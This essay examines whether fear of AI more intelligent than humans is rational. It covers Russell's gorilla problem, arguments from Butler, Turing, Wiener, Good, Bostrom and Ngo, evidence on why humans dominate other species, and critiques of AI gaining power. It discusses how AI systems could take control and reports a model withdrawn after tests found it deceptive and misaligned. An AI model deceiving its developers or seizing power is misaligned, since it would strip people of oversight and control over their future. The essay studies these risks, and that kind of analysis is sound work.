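# Fear of an intelligence smarter than humans: when it is rational, and whether the problem is tractable

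## The argument in five premises and where it came from

The gorilla problem is the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, named it in *Human Compatible* (2019). Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Their survival depends on decisions about forests, mines and national parks, made mostly by people who have nothing against gorillas.

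The usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent. If that is right, people who build a machine more intelligent than themselves may be putting humanity in the gorilla's place, and fear seems sensible. How sensible it is depends on several separate claims and on how their terms are defined.

### Terms

Most AI research has worked with Russell's definition of *intelligence*: a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. The machine need not be conscious, and its objectives can be anything. Russell's later essay *If We Succeed* (2022) defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. Together, the two definitions come close to making intelligence a form of power, when whether intelligence brings power should be an open question. It therefore helps to distinguish *capability*, what a system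 can do when someone gives it a task, from *power*, the ability to change the world in line with one's aims. Power also depends on resources and position, which even the best chess program in the world lacks.

Intelligence also has more than one dimension, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly concludes from this that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees either, but this does not help the chimpanzees. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, avoids most of this difficulty by defining superintelligence as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. This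 definition excludes chess computers and also the scientific community, which is too loosely organised to count as one intellect that you could hold a conversation with.

An agent's *final goals*, or *values*, are what it pursues for its own sake. Values are *unknown* when the people affected cannot state or verify them with confidence before the system acts. An AI system is *aligned* if it has the values its developers meant it to have, and *misaligned* otherwise. An aligned system could still do great harm if its developers meant it to. Russell, who began using the term in 2014, now regrets it. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) that he thinks the term has led people to aim for machines that match human wishes perfectly, a goal he calls unattainable.

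An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future. The gorillas illustrate the second possibility, since they still exist but don't control their future.

A modern AI system's values come from training, and nobody writes them in by hand. The system is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that together determine its output for any input. At first the numbers produce gibberish. An automatic procedure runs through enormous quantities of text and adjusts the numbers repeatedly until the network predicts well what comes next. In further rounds, people or other programs score the system's answers and actions, and the procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo therefore advises treating the training objective as a tool for shaping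 the system's motivations, one that may shape them badly, rather than as a specification of its goal. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) Developers have to find out what the finished system pursues, largely by testing it. In autumn 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

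### The five premises

With those terms in place, the case for fear comes down to this:

1. Humans dominate other species because of their intelligence.
2. A system with more intelligence than humans could gain power over humans.
3. An agent whose values are unknown may well want things that conflict with human control.
4. The values of the AI systems that people are now building are in fact poorly known.
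5. The probability of a catastrophe and the size of the stakes together warrant fear.

The list assumes that somebody will build a system more intelligent than humans, which the leading developers are at least trying to do. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from the companies' stated aim of building AI that can do anything a human can.

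Human dominance over animals serves as evidence that intelligence can bring power, but the five premises are not a proof in which each follows from the one before. If humans turned out to have become dominant for some other reason, a smarter machine might still gain power over them, but the argument would lose its best example.

The argument also depends on the word "unknown". The five premises require only that nobody can vouch for a superintelligence's goals and that a conflict is a realistic possibility. MIRI's version makes the stronger claim that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. The five premises are easier to defend and might justify fear, but they can't by themselves justify a forecast of extinction.

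On the last premise, Ngo distinguishes how likely the argument is to be correct from how seriously to take it, which people tend to confuse. In an example Ngo borrows from Russell, a message from space announces that aliens will land some time in the next century. The message may be a hoax and the aliens may be friendly, but humanity should still put a lot of work into preparing for the visit. Ngo warns against applying this reasoning to probabilities far below 1%, because an estimate that low would suggest a problem in the underlying concepts.

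### From Butler to Ngo

The comparison with animals is older than the computer. Samuel Butler made it in June 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, which he signed "Cellarius". He treated machines as a new kingdom of life that evolves with human help, and predicted that "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race". Humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler was oddly cheerful about this, because machines would need people to feed, mend and reproduce them, and so would presumably treat people well. But he saw that this need might not last, since people were already using machines to make machines, and he ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine on earth. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant it. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that did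 destroy its machines, and Russell finds him ambivalent there too.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, cited the novel in a 1951 lecture in Manchester when he told his audience to expect machines to take control at some stage. He was more guarded in his talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC Third Programme broadcast on 15 May that year. He said that even if people could keep a thinking machine subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Pigs or rats might in theory overtake humans too, he said, but people have lived beside them for so long without seeing them get much cleverer that they have stopped worrying. He considered the machine a closer danger, "remote but not astronomically remote".

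Turing also pointed out in that talk that a programmer can give a machine orders without understanding what they will lead to, just as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination. He expected that getting a machine to think would resemble teaching. Seventy-five years later, this fairly describes how developers train AI systems and why they are unsure what they have trained.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shifted the worry from the machine's intellect to its purpose. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed to existing checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after ten to twenty hours of practice. He worried that a machine may act faster than its makers can follow, so that they learn too late that they should have switched it off. He argued that they should therefore make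 sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. Suppose a country trains a learning machine on war games and lets it run a push-button war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener doubted that better obedience would solve this, because "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

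The premise about speed came separately, from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed humans at all such activities could design a better machine, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave humans far behind. In a passage quoted in Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, he calls this machine the last invention humans need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Yet the paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good also thought it more probable than not that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century, which did not happen.

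The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated intelligence and motive as separate. In the 2003 paper, he allows that a superintelligence might have serving humanity as its highest goal and no wish to rebel, or might have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to change it. Since such a system could become unstoppable, its initial motives matter a great deal. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which already mentions gorillas in its preface, developed this into a detailed case. The case relies heavily on two theses, orthogonality (almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal) and instrumental convergence (some means, such as survival and resources, serve almost any final goal). *The Economist* ended its review by recommending hard thought about "introducing a second intelligent species onto Earth".

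Russell, who named the gorilla problem, also argues that AI research has followed a flawed "standard model", in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. People cannot state what they want completely and correctly, and a more capable machine built this way is better at pursuing a misstated objective. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food and family turned to gold too.

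Ngo was dissatisfied with the existing arguments, partly because the early ones fit modern machine learning poorly, and rebuilt the case from four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; their goals will be misaligned with human ones; and they will end up in control of humanity's future. Ngo calls this the *second species argument* because humanity would become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo is most confident that people will build such AIs and least confident that these will be agents with large-scale goals, and concedes that the reasoning about goals may lean too heavily on treating AIs like people. The argument holds only if all four claims are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it (a made-up figure), the chance of all four would be about 41%.

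The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a very short version of the same argument in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024). Its one premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith acknowledges that this is "very far from airtight logic" but values it as an intuition pump. The argument assumes that AGIs would be more powerful, rather than deriving their power from their intelligence, and it leaves out what they would want. The comparison with arriving aliens is also imperfect because, as Carlsmith points out, humans get to build the AGIs.

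Less friendly readers have pointed to the same gaps. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), the essayist Mike Brock objects that the gorilla comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness without establishing which capacities would put humans in that position. He says an argument would have to identify what the machine can do and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. His criticism of the comparison seems right, and anyone defending the second premise has to explain both points.

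### Fear and tractability

If the five premises are true, we still need to ask whether the problem is *tractable*, meaning that more effort can be expected to reduce the danger by a worthwhile amount. How much fear the danger deserves doesn't settle this, because people may be able to do a lot about even a very serious danger.

A high risk of catastrophe doesn't show that the problem is intractable. Let *p* be the probability of an existential catastrophe if people carry on as they are, and *q* the probability if they make a serious additional effort. The case for fear depends on *p* and the stakes, while tractability depends on the difference between *p* and *q*, which can be large or almost zero when *p* is high. Russell's example is an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. People would have every reason to fear it and to start work on deflecting it straight away. Nor does a low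 risk show that the problem is tractable, since it might be one that no amount of effort could reduce.

Several of the people most worried about AI answer yes to both questions. Russell writes in the abstract of his lecture *How Not to Destroy the World with AI* that Turing was right to express concern but wrong to think doom inevitable. Carlsmith addresses the highest-stakes version of the alignment problem in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) and sketches how engineers might solve it. Bensinger and colleagues at MIRI expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, but they think a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it. They and Russell disagree about the remedy. MIRI puts its hope in governments, while Russell, in 2019, thought it very unlikely that governments or researchers would ever respond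 to the gorilla problem by ending progress in AI, and put his hope in designing the machines differently.

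## Whether human dominance rests on intelligence

The first premise is that humans dominate other species because of their intelligence. The dominance is easy to show with figures, but researchers on human evolution have disagreed for years about whether intelligence explains it. The answer affects how much people should worry about a clever machine.

### The extent of human dominance

People left Africa between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago as tropical foragers. They reached the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and by 5,000 years ago they lived in virtually every habitat on land except Antarctica and some islands in Oceania. No other land vertebrate has as wide a range, according to *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011).

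Many large animals disappeared after people arrived. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* lists 177 species of mammals weighing at least 10 kilograms that died out between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. The history of human settlement predicts where they died out far better than changes in climate do. Losses were severe where *Homo sapiens* was the first human-like species to arrive, and milder in Africa and southern Asia, where humans had a long history. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* attributes this pattern to unsustainable hunting. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* estimates that about 1,430 bird species, or one in nine, have gone extinct over the last 126,000 years, and that humans probably contributed to almost all of these losses. More than half of that total is a statistical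 estimate of species nobody has found yet.

Human dominance by weight is much more recent. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimate in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as people and their domestic mammals. People and their domestic mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, roughly 18 times as much as wild mammals, which are down to about 60 million tonnes according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). The African elephants of 1850 weighed about as much as all the wild land mammals alive today. The historical figures rest on limited data, but the change is too large for that to matter much. It is also too fast for biology to explain, because human brains have hardly changed since 1850.

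The gorilla problem is about who prevails when two species want different things. The research group AI Impacts uses land as its example in *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024): when humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get it. Humans look unimportant by other measures. David Klotz of Stuttgart Media University points out in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) that bacteria far outweigh humans, and that horseshoe crabs have existed for 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. But that long history doesn't help horseshoe crabs when humans want the same land.

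### Cleverness and culture

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, defends a version of the usual explanation that goes back to the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that is harmed by losing it. Prey therefore evolve armour, speed and poisons, and predators evolve ways around them, over many generations. Humans can work out a way around a defence in an afternoon. They build traps, remove toxins by cooking and drive herds into ambushes, while their prey can respond only by evolving.

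Pinker illustrates this with an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon saw among the Yanomamö. The men recognised an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance and filled it with smoke from burning pieces of old termite nest. They sealed the other exits where smoke came out, then dug several holes without finding the animal. One man tied a knot in a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened with their ears to the ground and marked where they heard the knot. He broke off the vine at the entrance and laid it along the surface as a measure. They dug where they had heard the knot and found the armadillo on the first attempt.

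This hunt took causal reasoning, but the men also talked, cooperated and used techniques that earlier generations had taught them. Pinker accepts this, and doesn't claim that humans owe their position to people thinking alone. He argues that know-how, language and cooperation between non-relatives evolved together, and that each made the others more valuable.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, who study cultural evolution, think that he still gives individual reasoning too much credit. They agree that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning and causal reasoning. But they argue that nobody is nearly smart enough to work out alone how to survive in even one habitat. People survive because they inherit knowledge built up over many generations, often without understanding why it works. Bitter manioc, for instance, contains cyanide and is edible only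 after extensive leaching and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* notes that even amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm in the long run. Even a clever cook who skipped the tedious steps would therefore not notice the harm when eating the meal.

Improvements don't always need much insight either. In 1824 Jens Reimer, a prominent hunter in West Greenland, wanted to steady his kayak enough to fire a gun from it. Trailing a line behind it didn't work, so he fastened a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating a European ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to come off. Younger hunters copied it anyway, but badly, and hid their crude rudders below the waterline out of embarrassment. They soon found that this let them shoot from their kayaks, and fifty years of small changes produced the modern kayak keel. Boyd and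 colleagues present this as an example of copying and luck, though Reimer did know what problem he was trying to solve.

Boyd and colleagues also have a mathematical objection to the view of Pinker's side. On that cognitive view, social learning helps because one person does the work of making a discovery and everyone else can copy it with little effort. Boyd and colleagues reply that such imitation is free riding. Suppose that people who work out a technique for themselves gain a benefit *b* but lose *c* in doing so. Imitators avoid that loss, but what they copy may be out of date or suit some other place, so they gain *b* only with probability *q*. While imitators are rare, *q* is close to 1 and they do better than people who learn for themselves, so imitation spreads. More and more imitators then copy other imitators, and *q* falls until *qb* = *b* − *c*. Everyone then gets *b* − *c* on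 average, the same as if nobody imitated.

Social learning therefore helps a population only if it also improves what the population knows. This can happen when people experiment on easy problems and copy others on hard ones, when they copy whoever has the best results, or when they start from their parents' bow and improve it slightly.

### Two Arctic cases

In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, took two ships to look for the Northwest Passage. It was the best-equipped expedition in the history of British polar exploration, with a select crew, an extensive library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the winter of 1846. When food ran short, the men left the ships and tried to escape on foot. They all died of starvation and scurvy, and lead from their tinned food may have contributed.

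The Netsilik Inuit have lived in the area for almost a thousand years. The name of the island's main harbour, Uqsuqtuuq, means "lots of fat", but getting at the fat takes a great deal of knowledge. To catch a seal in winter, Inuit hunters found its breathing holes under the snow and smelled each one to check that a seal still used it. They felt out the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler and laid a bit of down over the opening. Then they stood motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. To stand there, they needed tailored clothes made from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. Because the island has no trees, they also needed soapstone lamps that burned seal fat.

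Franklin's men had the same brains as the Netsilik, but in about two years they failed to learn enough to survive. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903 and asked the Netsilik to teach him. He and his crew later completed the first traverse of the Northwest Passage.

This isn't a perfect test. Two ships' crews were a lot of people to feed in a region where the Inuit lived in small groups, and sick men don't invent much. The sailors and the Netsilik were also equally intelligent and differed in culture, so culture was bound to explain the difference in how they fared. The case shows that human intelligence is not enough to survive there, but it doesn't show that such intelligence is unnecessary, since chimpanzees would not have developed the parka however long they had lived there.

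In the other case, the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland lost some of their ancestors' knowledge. The explorers Elisha Kane and Isaac Hayes, who wintered with them in 1853 and 1861, reported that the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows and arrows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears), and that their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that keep in heat. They couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few of the char in the local streams. Boyd and colleagues attribute this to an epidemic in the 1820s that killed the older people who knew how to make these things. On this account, the survivors had to bury the dead with their possessions, and for about 40 years they remembered kayaks and bows but could not recreate them. Around 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how to make the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their shrinking population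 began to grow.

This story dates the loss of the tools too late. *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018) reports that the Polar Inuit already had no bows, leisters or kayaks in 1818, when the explorer John Ross became the first European to meet them. The loss therefore came before the supposed epidemic, sometime during a long isolation that began in the seventeenth century. They went without the tools for more than 40 years, and it is less clear that anyone still remembered them. In 1903 one of the immigrants told the explorer Knud Rasmussen that the locals had not been shooting the many reindeer in their country and "did not know the implement" for spearing salmon.

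None of this weakens the main argument, and the longer gap probably strengthens it. The group lacked kayaks because it was so small. Kane counted 140 people in the whole region and Hayes, a few years later, about 100. Very little driftwood reaches the area, but the same people built kayaks there once somebody had taught them, so they had enough materials. They also had the ability, since the newcomers gave up their own sledges for the better local design. The Baffin Islanders' skills reached them largely by accident. *Living in an oasis* recounts that Qillarsuaq, whose long journey brought those skills to Greenland, had headed north after committing two killings.

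### Children, apes and ravens

If intelligence matters at all, some difference between human and ape minds must allow humans to build up culture. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, looked for this difference by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children were two and a half, old enough to talk but too young to have learned much from school. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre and had grown up in close contact with people. The children should have done better on every task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on the social tasks if humans have evolved specifically to learn from one another.

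| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space (tracking hidden rewards) | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind (following gaze, reading intentions) | 65% | 40% | 36% |

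Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children deal with objects about as well as chimpanzees do but already have special skills for learning from people. Those skills let them learn everything else their culture offers, including mathematics.

The tie on causality, however, depends on one task in which each subject had a single chance to use a stick to pull in a reward. In that task, 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of the children. On the other three causality tasks, the children averaged about 80% and the chimpanzees about 63%. Herrmann and colleagues concede that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, which would fit Pinker's view well.

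The social learning task measured whether chimpanzees used the demonstrator's method. Apes often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, so the 10% score doesn't mean that they can't learn by watching, either. Boyd and colleagues describe similar experiments with puzzle boxes, in which children copy even visibly useless steps, while chimpanzees mostly skip them. The chimpanzees are more efficient, but the children's habit of copying every step would keep a manioc recipe safe.

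The primatologists de Waal, Boesch, Horner and colleagues (2008) argued in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* that the comparison was unfair, because the children had a parent beside them, heard spoken instructions and dealt with a member of their own species, while the apes were alone, confined and tested by a human. This could handicap the apes on the social tasks in particular, since the objects in the physical tasks are the same whoever presents them, and apes had learned well from other apes in other experiments. Herrmann and colleagues replied that the only study to compare human and ape demonstrators directly had found no difference. They had also measured how comfortable their subjects were and were surprised to find the children shyer than the apes.

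The argument has continued since then. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* lists a number of studies that reported a human advantage, and in all of them only the apes were in cages. The groups also differed in age and preparation. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, though hardly anyone denies that it exists. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* describes the long-standing complaint about double standards but says that most researchers who study wild apes have no doubt that humans are the most cultural primates.

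Later results with other animals were more surprising. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 13 macaques and 5 baboons. These monkeys have much smaller brains than apes, but their scores were largely comparable. The chimpanzees beat the macaques only at spatial tasks and tool use. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted the tasks for eight hand-raised ravens. The ravens performed much like adult apes on quantities, causality and all three kinds of social task.

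Monkeys, ravens and apes may really be about equally clever, with humans far ahead of them all, or the tasks, which people designed to test for human skills, may be too crude to tell other animals apart. Both teams raise the second possibility, and with only eight ravens and eighteen monkeys tested, it would be rash to rule it out.

### Elephants, moths and a threshold

Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but they don't dominate moths in any obvious sense. AI Impacts lists this among the objections to the second species argument, and Klotz gives similar evidence. Mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, because large brains mean longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Being small, eating almost anything and living in a burrow helped animals survive the asteroid that wiped out most species 66 million years ago, but palaeontologists haven't identified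 brain size as a factor.

Dominance does not rise steadily with intelligence from moths through elephants and ravens to chimpanzees. But there could still be a threshold below which extra intelligence brings little dominance, and cumulative culture is the obvious candidate. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* reports simulations of evolving populations in which learners copy with varying accuracy. In populations where social learning is already widespread, large brains and heavy reliance on social learning evolve under a wide range of conditions only when accuracy exceeds 85%. In populations that start out learning mostly alone, which is more realistic, the required accuracy rises to nearly 100%. The simulations are deliberately biased against social learning, so the exact figures may be too high.

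A simple calculation shows why accurate copying makes such a difference. Let *N* people each add an amount *i* of useful knowledge per generation, and let a fraction *f* of the existing stock survive each handover to the next generation. The stock stops growing when losses equal gains, at

*K* = *Ni* / (1 − *f*).

If half the knowledge survives each handover, the stock levels off at twice what one generation adds. It levels off at ten times that amount if 90% survives, and at a hundred times if 99% does. Making everyone twice as inventive only doubles the stock. The formula overstates how much large groups know, because different people often make the same discovery, but it fits the Polar Inuit. They had a hundred-odd people, so *N* was tiny and a few deaths could lower *f* a lot.

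On this account, elephants gain little from being cleverer than moths because, unlike humans, neither species builds up knowledge. Boyd and colleagues find no convincing example of a non-human animal whose culture accumulates things that individuals could not learn alone.

That is still only one species, and nobody can tell from one species where the threshold lies or whether there is another above the human level. This weakens the comparison with gorillas. If cumulative culture was the decisive step, humans have already taken it, and a smarter machine might have much more of a capacity that humans also have but gorillas almost entirely lack.

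### What the two explanations imply for machines

Pinker argues that humans dominate other animals because they can invent a new attack long before their prey can evolve a defence. If so, a machine that planned much faster than people could react might have a similar advantage over them. Pinker himself is not alarmed, since he sees no reason why intelligence should bring a drive to dominate. The analogy is also weakened by the fact that people, unlike prey, can notice a new threat and change their defences within months or days. A machine would therefore have to act faster than human institutions, which is much harder than acting faster than natural selection.

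If human dominance rests on culture, a single clever machine is less worrying. Like Franklin, it would have excellent equipment and a good mind but lack local knowledge. It would also face the accumulated knowledge of billions of people who can cooperate, so outthinking any one of them would not be enough.

Current AI systems, however, start more like Amundsen after his winters with the Netsilik than like Franklin, because developers train them on an enormous part of what people have written down. A computer can also copy a trained network without errors, so in the formula *f* is practically 1 for whatever the network has learned, and *N* is as large as the available hardware allows. Developers can collect what many copies have learned and train the next version on it. Human culture does well under these conditions. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews laboratory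 experiments in which chains of people passed on paper aeroplanes, baskets and solutions to problems. Improvements accumulated more readily when transmission was more faithful and when groups were larger or partly connected, and they could accumulate even if nobody understood why a design worked.

There are reasons to expect less than the formula suggests. A thousand identical copies will tend to have the same ideas and blind spots, so they don't add as much invention as a thousand different people would. What one copy learns on a job reaches the others only if someone, or the system itself, records it and passes it on. The written record also leaves out much of what skilled people know how to do with their hands. A machine that only absorbs human knowledge is an imitator in Boyd's sense, and it adds nothing to that knowledge until it tests new ideas against the world.

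However, a sufficiently capable machine might depend on culture less than people do. In *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, Taylor-Davies (2026) simulated foragers learning which mushrooms were poisonous and varied how many of a mushroom's features they could perceive. Learning from others helped most at intermediate levels. Foragers that perceived almost nothing had little worth passing on, and those that perceived nearly everything gained less from their neighbours because they could learn well enough alone. This simulation can't settle much about superintelligence, but it suggests a gap in the cultural argument. Boyd and colleagues show that no human is clever enough to do without inherited knowledge, which leaves open whether something much cleverer could.

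The first premise therefore needs rewording. Humans dominate other large animals because mental abilities that other species lack let them accumulate knowledge over generations and act on it together. Intelligence is necessary in this version, but an individual's brainpower is only part of the explanation. A machine would gain dominance the way humans did only if it, or many copies of it, surpassed what people can do collectively. Even then, its greater capability would not necessarily give it power.

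## Whether more intelligence brings more power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they think people can prevent it from gaining much power. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is probably the best-known challenge to the second premise, that a system more intelligent than humans could gain power over them.

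Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people would lose control of AI only if growing capability first gave AI systems a great deal of power. Many people who fear superintelligence think this is more or less inevitable, so they work on alignment to keep a powerful system from acting against people. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment can be the main defence, and want to stop capable systems from acquiring the power.

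### Tools, chance and slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue, much as Boyd and colleagues do, that accumulated knowledge and tools made humans powerful. They consider AI one more tool, so they think the relevant comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI. They see no useful sense in which AI alone would be the more intelligent of the two.

They admit that chess is an exception, because a grandmaster with an engine can hardly do better than play whatever the engine recommends. They attribute this to the machine's speed and expect few real tasks to be like chess. If they are wrong, people might have to let their AI assistants make the decisions in order to keep up with AI acting alone, which would leave them with little real control.

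Chance also limits what intelligence can do. Narayanan and Kapoor call the error that nobody can remove "irreducible error". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

A common way to score forecasts shows what they mean. Take the probability that the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. If the event has probability *p* on the available information and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

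(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

and lower is better. Skill can reduce the first term to zero but can't touch the second. For an election where *p* is 0.6, a perfect forecaster scores 0.24 on average, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

This limit depends on what the forecaster knows. Better polls push *p* towards 0 or 1 and shrink the second term. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in a guide to their thesis in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They also respond there to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so people are unlikely to be close to the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people forecast well because of training and tools, which AI will improve too. In their view, enormous amounts of calculation also add little to forecasting, unlike in chess.

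They may be right about forecasting, but forecasting matters less for power than they suggest. Humans can't predict the weather a year ahead any better than gorillas can, yet humans control the forests where gorillas live.

Their last argument is that societies adopt new technology slowly. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from replacing the steam engine with an electric motor until they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Generative AI seemed to spread much faster, with 40% of American adults using it by August 2024, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

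Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades of careful trials. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals.

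All this is good evidence that AI will take decades to transform medicine or law. It is weaker evidence about a system that gains power without anyone's permission, which would not have to wait for a hospital to reorganise before breaking into its computers. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis because they say it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. Leaving it out is reasonable in an essay about the economy, but it is a serious gap when the question is who could gain power over whom.

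Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul on 9 July, calls the whole framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". His example is recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion, though he doubts that even this would quickly produce superintelligence. In the transcript published by AI as Normal Technology, he points out that clinical trials of a new treatment can take 10 to 15 years, and no amount of computation in a laboratory will replace them. Still, according to the guide, the whole thesis might be wrong, and this is more likely if AI comes to improve itself.

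Narayanan and Kapoor concede a lot with this condition, because people who fear superintelligence are mostly afraid of what would come after such a discontinuity. They have a strong case about AI as it spreads through an economy that people run, but they don't claim to describe what happens later.

### Chess at material odds

Chess games can measure how far skill makes up for a shortage of resources. People have played more than a million games against versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, that start without some of their pieces.

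Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

This gives 50% for equal ratings and 1/1.1, or about 91%, for a lead of 400 points. An early version of Leela also scored about 91% against the grandmaster Andrew Tang in games where both sides started with all their pieces. According to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*, Tang took 4 points out of 44, from one win and six draws.

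An ordinary engine evaluates moves as if the replies will be perfect, so it has little basis for choosing between moves in a lost position. The handicapped versions choose moves differently. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that at odds, creating and maintaining tension matters more, even if it means giving up another pawn or two. Over one month, an engine playing without a knight scored 92% against opponents with an average rating of 2389, about the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster.

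Most of those games were fast. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a stricter test in which the humans played for prize money and had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. The engine moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. It played 31 games without a rook, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. By the Elo formula, that score of 22 out of 31, or 71%, corresponds to a rating 155 points above its opponents' average. The humans' average was 2166, so the engine performed like a player rated 2321.

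The humans who won had to play almost perfectly. Nobody won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, measured by another engine, and some players lost despite scoring above 90%. The engine giving odds kept the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something.

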